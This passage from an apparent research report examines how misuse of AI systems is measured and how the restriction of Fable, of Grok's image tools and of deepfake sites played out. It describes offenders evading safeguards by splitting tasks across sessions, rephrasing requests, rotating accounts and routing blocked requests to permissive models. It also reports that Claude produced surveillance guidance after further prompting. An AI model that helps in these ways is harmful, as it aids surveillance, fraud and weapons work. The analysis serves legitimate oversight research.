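The suspension also left no unaffected users. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, researchers could have compared them with Americans before and after the order. Users of other AI services are a poor comparison group, because Fable's users probably switched to those services. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable. IBM's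 *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* mentions another alternative, an open-weight model without guardrails called GLM-5.2. If these models are adequate substitutes for Fable, the suspension moved misuse more than it reduced it. However, Anthropic had an interest in saying that other models could do the same work, and its comparison covered one set of vulnerabilities, not everything an attacker might want from Fable.

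The return of access to Fable can't serve as a second test of the same change. Fable came back with a new classifier that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, after which they needed credits. If misuse stayed low in July, the reason could be the classifier, the price or the alternatives that people had found in June.

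Other abrupt restrictions, including those on Grok's image tools in January 2026 and the closure of deepfake sites, affected tools that people had used for longer.

### The outcome data these studies need

It is unclear whether anyone has published an estimate of how vetting, limited release, identity checks or the Fable suspension affected misuse. When Fable returned, Anthropic said that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from a test of the classifier on one jailbreak and does not measure the effect of suspending the model.

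The booter researchers could estimate the effects of police closing websites because their decoy servers had been counting attacks for years and did not depend on those websites. A study of AI access needs a similar daily or weekly record that starts well before the change and comes from a source that does not depend on the restricted service. The suspended model's own logs cannot provide this because they fall to zero when the model is suspended. Anthropic's logs for Opus 4.8 could show whether misuse moved to its older model, and pooled counts from rival developers could show whether it moved to theirs. Neither would cover models that people run on their own computers. Decoy computers, insurance claims and police reports could, because they record attacks regardless of the tool used.

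Such broad records also contain much unrelated crime. Suppose weekly intrusions normally vary by about 10% around their trend, independently from week to week. Even if a researcher knew that trend exactly, a 19-day suspension would have to cut intrusions by about 17% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If attackers had used Fable in 2% of intrusions and every one of them had given up, the fall would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation. Detecting a 2% fall with the same data would have required a suspension of nearly four years.

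## What happened when AI image tools and deepfake sites were restricted

People often request or post sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people) where outsiders can count them. This makes restrictions on deepfake tools and sites easier to study than the suspension of Fable. In 2025, a major deepfake site closed and a site for sharing image models banned models of real people. In January 2026, xAI limited the image tools of its chatbot, Grok. Researchers and reporters measured some of what followed, both on the restricted services and elsewhere.

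### Grok on X

Grok's account on the social network X replies to users in public. According to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, X introduced a feature in late December 2025 for editing images, including those posted by other people. Many users asked Grok to undress the women in them. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase.

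On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. TechSpot (2026) quotes the company as saying this applied to all users, including subscribers. X also announced further limits in places where such content is illegal, without naming them, according to NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*.

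Estimates of how many of the 4.4 million images were sexual depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, also counted men and children, and estimated 65% from a random sample of 20,000 images. Fortune (2026) reports another researcher's figure of 85%.

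AI Forensics, a European non-profit, appears to be the only group that has published the share both before and after the restrictions. Its brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), classifies images by whether they show people in "minimal attire". The table lists its figures alongside the counts of all images and the later tests of Grok outside its X account.

| Dates | Where | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
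| 22–30 December | X account | 311,762 images of all kinds |
| 25 December–1 January | X account | 53% of 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal attire |
| 31 December–8 January | X account | More than 4.4 million images of all kinds |
| 13–14 January | X account | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| 14–16 January | Chatbot | Sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 test prompts (82%) |
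| 19 January | User conversations with Grok | Most of 2,000 contained nudity or sexual activity |
| 27–28 January | Chatbot | Sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 test prompts (67%) |

Both the total number of images and the sexualised share seem to have fallen on X. Conger and colleagues describe the fall in the total as significant but give no figure, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Combined with a fall in the share from 53% to 10%, that would have cut the number of images showing minimal attire by about 96%.

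The edit block may not have caused the fall in the share, because AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13–14 January and X announced the block on the 14th. However, xAI may have introduced the block before X announced it, or added other filters without saying so. The paywall could also have lowered the share, but only if subscribers asked for sexualised images less often than other users. The craze, which began with one celebrity's post, could also have faded by itself. Daily counts for all of January would help to separate these explanations.

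Some users got around the restriction by changing their requests. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Researchers who counted only bikini images would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

### Grok's app and website

Neither the paywall nor the edit block on X covered Grok's separate app and website. In a Reuters test reported by NDTV, nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 82% of the requests in the first round and 67% in the second. If the prompts were independent and nothing had changed between the rounds, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in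 ten. The reporters could not tell whether the model, its rules or chance explained the difference.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so Grok's compliance was technically avoidable. However, the reporters did not measure how many legitimate edits the other chatbots refuse.

AI Forensics' 2,000 conversations show that people were still using Grok to make sexual images after the restrictions on X. The group found that users could avoid the limits by using the website or Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool (Euronews, 2026). But AI Forensics did not compare these conversations with a similar sample from early January, so the sample does not show how many people moved there from X.

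The images also remained available for months. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Guides to evading the limits were circulating publicly. Some of the images may predate the restrictions, so their presence is better evidence of poor removal than of new misuse.

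### Possible comparison groups for Grok

xAI could use its own logs to estimate what would have happened on X without the paywall. The app is one possible comparison, because users could still make images there without paying, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Its figures would show how far interest in such images was fading anyway.

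The comparison would overstate the paywall's effect if users blocked on X moved to the app. xAI could check this by linking accounts on the two services and counting people who started using the app just after X blocked them. People who already subscribed to X are another useful comparison because they kept their access. They may differ from other users, but they had less reason to move to the app.

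Comparing places with and without the regional limits can help estimate the effect of those limits only. The paywall and the edit block applied everywhere, so their effects would largely cancel out in the comparison, and there is no region without them to compare against. Outsiders cannot make the comparison with confidence while X keeps the list of places secret. Users can also disguise their location, which would make misuse appear to move to an unrestricted country. Researchers would have to leave out Malaysia and Indonesia for at least part of January, because both blocked Grok altogether on the 12th.

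Some of the missing evidence may still emerge. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Canada's privacy commissioner asked xAI to suspend Grok Imagine until it could demonstrate that its safeguards worked. xAI refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards are effective. Combined counts for X, the app and the website would be far more useful in those reports than a refusal rate for any one of them.

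### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studied three other sites after these two events.

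One site was 4chan, an anonymous forum, where the researchers followed a board for sexual requests. They read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classified 86.1% as requests for deepfakes. They called the other two sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Their data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

For each deepfake section, the researchers built a synthetic control by weighting other pornographic sections of the same site to match the deepfake section's earlier activity. They counted posts on all three sites and, on Websites A and B, also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting. The last column of the table is the probability that the deepfake section would have a rank at least as extreme if the events had no effect and every section were equally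 likely to show the largest change.

| Site and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap from the synthetic control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
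| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven series rose more than any comparison section did. Posts tagged "Fakes" did not clearly change, and the fall in "Celebrities" could easily be due to chance. The researchers dropped two other series, the numbers of contributors to "Fakes" and to "Celebrities", because no mix of other sections had matched them well before the events.

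The increases were substantial, equal to about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole study on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth in Website B's "AI-generated" section. But the 4chan result is weaker than Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest. They mark it as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value possible with ten sections, but one of the ten will always rank first. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, and its sections may have recovered at different speeds.

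Activity on Website A began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, more than six weeks before the House vote. The researchers repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the date of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found similar average gaps of 763 posts and 103 contributors. With the earlier date, the fit before the start was much better relative to the fit after it. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, but the closure of MrDeepfakes in May cannot have started the rise.

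Tags on Website B are also hard to interpret because users choose their own. Some may have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to "AI-generated" without posting more. The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, and it can cover images of invented people. Posts in that section dipped until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is a slow response if people were looking to replace a site that closed on 5 May.

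Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mostly moved activity to other sites. They have good evidence that the events did not suppress deepfakes on these three sites, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes, because they did not trace individual users. Movement alone also makes the size of the increase hard to explain. Their table lists 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over what they describe as a seven-year life, an average of about 130 a week. Website A gained more than five times as many. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average by the end, most of the new posts must have come from somewhere else.

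### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI models that generate images, banned models that reproduce a real person's likeness. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual AI images, cites a 404 Media article whose headline called the ban a "major blow" to this kind of pornography. Roughly 5,000 of the banned models were reportedly moved to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, although that number is unconfirmed.

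The reported move shows that a ban on one site need not make the models unavailable, but it is little evidence of how many people use them. Suppose 5,000 models had 100,000 downloads a month on Civitai, and all of them reappeared on Hugging Face, where fewer people found them and monthly downloads fell to 20,000. Downloads would have fallen by 80% even though every model was still available. If instead only the 50 most popular models reappeared, 99% of the models would be gone, but use might hardly change.

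Downloads are an imperfect measure too. Someone who saved a model before the ban can keep making images with it at home, so misuse could continue for years after the last download. To estimate total use, a researcher would need download counts from both sites, and preferably counts of new images from forums that neither site runs.

Civitai also paused card payments on 23 May, which could have reduced activity across the whole site. Comparing all downloads before and after May would therefore mix the effect of the ban with the effect of the payment pause. Models of fictional characters could help separate the two, because the pause could have affected them but the ban on depicting real people did not apply to them.

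### Twenty-two governance events

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in deepfake incidents around the dates of 22 laws, platform policies, standards and international declarations. The first was a Texas law on election deepfakes in September 2019, and the last was the start of the EU AI Act's prohibitions in February 2025. They used 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly media-reported cases.

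The researchers first estimated how many incidents to expect each month. Their model used the trend over time, Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They then calculated

excess risk = log(observed incidents ÷ expected incidents)

and compared its average over the three months before each event with its average over the three months after. The table gives the six results that the paper reports individually, in standard deviations. The p-values allow for the number of tests.

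| Event | Change in excess risk | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Texas election deepfake law, September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake law, January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

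Abraham and colleagues take the TikTok result as evidence that early action by platforms worked, but the result rests on very few cases. From July 2020 to February 2022, the database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. If incidents occur independently at that rate, there is a 41% chance of none in three months, so one or two news stories could produce much of the apparent change. The fall may also have started before the policy, since a low period begins in July 2020 in the paper's own analysis of the long-term pattern. The database also covers deepfakes everywhere, most of which TikTok's rules could not have prevented.

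The evidence that Facebook's challenge caused harm is no more convincing, because California's law and Facebook's ban on deepfakes both followed within six weeks, so the three-month comparisons overlap.

The researchers also grouped events into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Excess risk rose significantly after the waves of January 2020 and January 2022, by 1.00 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively. The changes after the October 2023 (+0.26) and March 2024 (−0.16) waves were not significant. The researchers describe the first two increases as consistent with a rise that was already under way.

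They argue that international frameworks failed because they could not reach anonymous users of freely available tools. That is plausible, but a three-month window is a poor test of legislation that takes effect slowly. The EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect six months after the Act entered into force, so the first comparison could not have shown any effect of enforcing them.

### Overlapping events, publicity and better tools

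Several of these restrictions came so close together that researchers cannot easily separate their effects. The table shows how many relevant events fell within about ten weeks in spring 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Deadline for risk assessments under Britain's Online Safety Act |
| 14–25 April | 4chan is offline |
| 23 April | Civitai adjusts its policies and content rules |
| 28 April | The House passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
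| 5 May | MrDeepfakes closes |
| 19 May | The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law |
| 23 May | Civitai pauses card payments |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the House vote and the closure as a single event, since the data can't separate their effects. Their result is therefore not an estimate of what closing a site does. A law might deter some people while a closure sends others elsewhere, and their result would reflect only the combined effect. Comparing several countries would help isolate the effect of a law that applies in one of them, but not the effect of closing a site that people visit from all over the world.

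Publicity can change both how much misuse occurs and how much of it people notice. Coverage of Grok alerted victims and regulators, but it also showed potential users what the tool could do. Abraham and colleagues estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although the estimate was not statistically significant. Adjusting for searches reduces the influence of publicity but can't separate new misuse from cases found because reporters looked harder. Companies also tend to act when publicity peaks, as X did in January, so some decline afterwards is likely even if the action has no effect.

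Improvements in deepfake software could seriously confound the results of the study of the three sites. Its synthetic controls consist of other kinds of pornography, most of which do not depend on AI. If deepfake software became easier to use in summer 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than the controls even without a new law or a closure. The controls matched the deepfake sections well before the events, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because software can improve suddenly. Sections for AI-made images of fictional characters would be a more informative comparison, since better software should increase activity there too.

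Abraham and colleagues try to adjust for improvements in the tools by using how many GitHub users have starred each one. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period they identified. But the tools had also become much more popular, so their measure of excess risk was close to its long-run average. A star does not show that anyone used the tool, so it is unclear whether misuse per user had changed.

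### Where misuse fell and for how long

The evidence for a reduction is strongest in the places where a restriction applied directly.

| Restriction | What fell | How long the evidence lasts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Grok's X account | Share of images showing minimal attire, from 53% to under 10% | About two weeks between measurements; Reuters still saw less sexualised imagery there at the end of January | Grok's app and website still produced sexualised images |
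| Closure of MrDeepfakes | Activity on the site, because it no longer existed | The site was still closed in January 2026 | Posts rose on three other sites over the next 23 weeks |
| Civitai's ban | Permitted models of real people on Civitai | No published measurement of use | About 5,000 models reportedly moved to Hugging Face |
| TikTok's 2020 policy | Excess risk in worldwide incident reports | Three months | No separate measurement |

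None of these studies measured total misuse, so they can't show what share of the prevented cases moved elsewhere. For Grok, that share could be anywhere from very small to nearly all. For MrDeepfakes, dividing the gains on other sites by the posts it lost would give a displacement rate far above 100%, which makes sense only if other causes produced much of the growth.

Even if a restriction only moves misuse to another service, it can reduce harm if the images do less damage there. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts. A woman who shared a photograph on X could find an altered version directly underneath, where her friends and colleagues would see it. If a user instead made the image in the app and kept it there, he would still have violated her privacy but would not have humiliated her in public. Both cases would add the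 same amount to a count of images, so a study of displacement should also record who sees the images and whether they reach the victim.

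## Misuse records from deployed systems

People who make sexual deepfakes often post them publicly. Most other misuse happens in private conversations with an AI system, where the provider may be the only outsider able to see it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of what they find. These records describe real offenders with their own aims, whom red teams and trial participants can only imitate. However, the records cover only offenders who were caught.

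### What the providers publish

Threat reports describe selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Its successor, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and covert influence operations, among other cases. Google's account, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), is less detailed. Joyce told a US House subcommittee that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the only such case Google had confirmed, but she expected that attackers were already using other flaws found this way.

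Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the longest of the 2026 reports, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance, weapons development and risky biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

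In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out up to 90% of the tactical steps, although some researchers noted that there was little independent validation. The 90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, but doesn't measure how many requests the safeguards stopped or how far the attackers would have got without Claude. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated.

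Providers also count banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous six months. The company does not explain the rise or break the total down by type of violation. The total includes accounts of people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, as well as people who tried to cause harm.

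The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, according to Anthropic. The company also alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude and collect the answers for training. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in similar copying campaigns. A few such campaigns could make up most of the accounts in a ban count.

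Banned users filed 398,000 appeals with Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were mistaken, because some wrongly banned users will not appeal and people who open throwaway accounts for fraud have little reason to.

### How the safeguards performed

The threat reports contain some evidence about safeguards, mostly in the details of individual cases. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer. The safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, and he built a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. His case resembles GAO's covert test, in which investigators got what they wanted despite many refusals.

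Other users rephrased or disguised their requests. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, it complied across many sessions without intervention. Claude refused when two Iranian security units asked for propaganda or profiles of people, but it often helped them with the software they used for surveillance.

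Sometimes a single conversation was not enough to reveal the misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in an exchange showed that the studio was telling its customers they were talking to real people.

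Anthropic designed its biology classifiers to stop novices from making known biological weapons. The classifiers blocked that kind of research but largely did not impede two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Their work was new and had possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. These cases support its claim that a classifier cannot reliably infer intent from a technical question, but they do not test whether vetting would work better.

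Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. This is weak evidence that those safeguards work, because the public had access to Fable for only about two of the nine months covered, only selected organisations had access to Mythos, and more careful offenders may have gone undetected.

The most precise figures in these publications come from tests. OpenAI measured how often automated attacks could recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request, which would help someone copy the model. According to OKDIARIO, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Calculating a comparable figure for live misuse would require knowing the number of attempts, including undetected ones. Joyce testified that lessons from Google's investigations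 improve its classifiers and models, but gave no performance figures.

### After a refusal or a ban

Case studies can also reveal what offenders did next. The table gives six examples from Anthropic.

| Case | What stood in the way | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virologists covert access to Claude | A classifier blocked requests; Anthropic banned the accounts | The operator returned within days and sent biology requests to more permissive models |
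| Researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals | Classifiers on the stronger models | The researcher spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Group in Yemen developing guided rockets | Many blocked requests, then bans | The group already had simulation tools that worked without Claude |
| Consultant building a phone surveillance system for Mali | A ban | The finished system kept running on local AI models |
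| Alleged copying of Claude by Alibaba | Bans on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Traffic quickly moved to a second pool |
| Criminals seeking an unreleased Claude model | Access controls | More than a dozen approaches failed |

The virology platform is unusually clear evidence of displacement. Its developer described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Anthropic's blocks, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented the job as reducing over-refusal.

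Moving to a weaker tool can still reduce harm. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own product here, but the researcher did have to use models that the company considers incapable of expert biology.

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour. In October 2025, it described a probably Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. In 2026, it banned the accounts of a Cambodian scam operation and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

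None of these cases can establish what share of offenders move to another tool. A provider may recognise someone who returns, but it usually cannot tell whether someone who does not return has given up or switched to a rival.

### Why recorded misuse can rise while misuse falls

A better monitor can push recorded misuse up even as it deters offenders, as an earlier example showed, because

recorded cases = actual cases × detection rate.

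If misuse falls from 1,000 cases to 600 while the provider's detection rate rises from 20% to 50%, recorded cases rise from 200 to 300, even though missed cases fall from 800 to 300.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 600 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 300 |
| Undetected cases | 800 | 300 |

Recorded cases can also fall while misuse rises. This would happen if misuse doubled but offenders learned to hide, cutting the detection rate from 50% to 20%.

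By the same formula, if the number of accounts that deserved a ban had stayed the same and few bans were mistaken, Anthropic's detection rate would have had to rise almost eightfold to produce its ban counts. Because the rate cannot exceed 100%, this would be possible only if Anthropic had previously caught less than about 13% of such accounts.

Misuse records are particularly difficult to compare over time when a provider uses its findings to improve detection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then expanded its monitoring to cover warning signs from that analysis. If it finds more such accounts the following year, part of the increase will come from the new monitoring.

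Detection also affects which offenders appear in the records. Anthropic points out that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because skilled offenders give their work a plausible purpose. Monitors therefore tend to catch careless people, while threat reports tend to feature the most striking cases among those caught. The two biases may partly offset each other, but nobody can tell by how much without estimating what the monitors miss.

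### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to find undetected misuse is to review traffic at random, whether or not a monitor flagged it. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a month and reviewers read 20,000 of them. If they find eight cases of misuse, the estimated total is

(8 ÷ 20,000) × 100 million = 40,000.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17,000 to 79,000. If the monitors correctly flagged 10,000 conversations that month, they caught an estimated 25% of the misuse, but the true figure could be from 13% to 58%.

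The estimate includes only misuse that reviewers can recognise. Someone reading a single conversation from the dating apps would probably have judged it harmless. Sampling whole accounts would help, because the reviewer could then see thousands of invented people with the same owner. It would not help against an offender who spreads the work over 29 accounts, unless the provider can link them.

In a more targeted search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This was a good way to find risky projects, but it did not sample Claude's users at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate misuse in general.

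### Planting test accounts

A provider can also authorise testers to behave like offenders on live accounts without telling the people who review flags. Since the provider knows how many test accounts exist, it can calculate the detection rate directly. If its monitors catch 30 out of 100 test accounts, the rate is 30%, with a confidence interval of about 21% to 40%. If they also catch 300 real cases, the estimated total of real cases is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000.

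Planted accounts can also measure how long a provider takes to suspend an account, which matters when a misuser needs only one good answer. A provider with 100 planted accounts could find out whether the late suspension in GAO's test was typical.

A detection rate measured with testers applies to real offenders only if the testers behave like them. Offenders use stolen keys, split tasks between accounts and hide their location, so testers who open ordinary accounts and make blunt requests would be detected more often than real offenders. The provider must also remove the test accounts from its misuse statistics and make sure nobody reports the testers to the police.

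### Comparing two detectors

The third method needs two detectors that find cases independently. Suppose detector A finds 200 cases, detector B finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. B found 60 of A's 200 cases, or 30%. If B also finds 30% of all cases, its 150 cases imply a total of

150 ÷ 0.3 = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500.

Between them, the detectors found 290 different cases (200 + 150 − 60), so they missed about 210. Chance alone would give this estimate a margin of error of about 80.

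The true number is higher than the estimate if both detectors miss the same cases. Suppose there are 700 more cases in which offenders disguised their requests so well that neither detector could find them. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 500, although the true total would be 1,200. This is a serious problem for AI monitors. Karne found that combining two of them helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

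The method overestimates the total if the detectors specialise in different cases, because their lists then overlap too little. Anthropic's child-safety figures are an extreme example. In the first half of 2026, the company made 12,614 reports after matching uploads to known abuse images and 2,018 after a classifier identified previously unconfirmed material. These categories are designed to hardly overlap, so the method would produce an enormous and meaningless total.

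Detectors that use different kinds of information are more likely to be independent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways of finding misuse. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from the investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, and of a Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. To use such tips for an estimate, Anthropic and its partners would have to draw up their lists of cases separately before comparing them. Otherwise, a tip leads Anthropic to a case that its own tools might never have found, which inflates the overlap between the lists.

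### Evidence from outside the providers

Incident databases, police investigations and criminal forums can reveal misuse of models that no provider monitors. Each also leaves out particular kinds of cases.

Goldstein and Sastry compare AI incident databases with those in healthcare and aviation, which often record near misses and harmless events as well as actual harm. A blocked attempt at misuse is a kind of near miss, but journalists seldom hear of one, so a database built from news stories will contain many failures of safeguards and few successes. Its count also depends on how hard reporters look, a problem that affected the analysis of deepfake incidents around 22 governance events. Goldstein and Sastry suggest letting people report anonymously to a trusted third party, which could bring in more of the missing cases.

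Police can examine a suspect's devices and learn which tools they tried, including models running on the suspect's own computer. Cases such as the shootings in Florida and Canada are valuable because investigators can use this evidence to trace the offender's actions from the first request to the attack. But an investigation usually begins with a crime or a credible threat, so police files rarely include someone who gave up after a refusal.

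Journalists and researchers can follow discussions on criminal forums, interview offenders and study leaked chat logs, as Goldstein and Sastry recommend. To learn about safeguards, a researcher could sort posts by whether the writer gave up, lost time or switched tools after a refusal or a ban. Counting these posts would probably overstate displacement to other tools, because people who sell workarounds want to advertise them and those who give up have little reason to keep posting.

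Offenders' claims also need checking. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026. Its operators asked ChatGPT to help find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. If people exaggerate in reports to their own employers, they may well exaggerate on a forum too.

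Trade in stolen access is less direct evidence, but it does not depend on what offenders say about themselves. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys to its service, and resellers who replace each key when its allowance runs out. The trade suggests that some offenders find it hard or risky to open their own accounts. But the key's owner also gets the bill and the suspicion, so people would probably buy stolen keys even if access controls were weak. These controls did not stop one determined hacker, who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys.

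Outside evidence can also corroborate a provider's case studies. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi that Anthropic had seen Russian spies use. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of the attack but does not show how much Claude contributed to it.

### The privacy cost of looking harder

Every method of finding hidden misuse exposes the conversations of innocent people. In the random sampling example, reviewers would read 19,992 harmless conversations to find eight harmful ones, and some of the harmless ones would concern users' health, legal troubles or trade secrets. Goldstein and Sastry suggest monitoring some users or periods more closely than others, such as unverified accounts or the weeks around an election. This would spare most people close monitoring, but the provider would learn less about misuse elsewhere.

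Some business customers arrange for an AI provider not to store their conversations. This protects patients' privacy and trade secrets, but the virology platform used it to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic now argues that it needs to retain some data to make advanced biological capabilities safe. Retention also reduces users' privacy. According to its own report, Anthropic learned about a national research programme from progress reports that a scientist had written with Claude, and it does not claim that the scientist meant any harm.

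Developers can reduce users' exposure with privacy-preserving analysis. In one form, software removes names from conversations, summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This works well for common misuse such as scams, but if the minimum is 50 accounts, analysts won't see a group of three people designing a weapon. Developers must also be able to trace a group back to its accounts before they can ban anyone, so users' privacy depends on who may do that and when.

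Another option is to have the customer keep the data and review the flags, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That suits a bank worried about stolen credentials or a dishonest employee, but it would not help if the customer were the offender, as the operator of the virology platform was.

### What outside researchers can see

Outside researchers can read the threat reports and ban totals. They can also use the web domains and network addresses that Anthropic publishes with many of its cases. These details help security teams look for the same offenders on their own systems. Anthropic also publishes content moderation reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of its chatbot.

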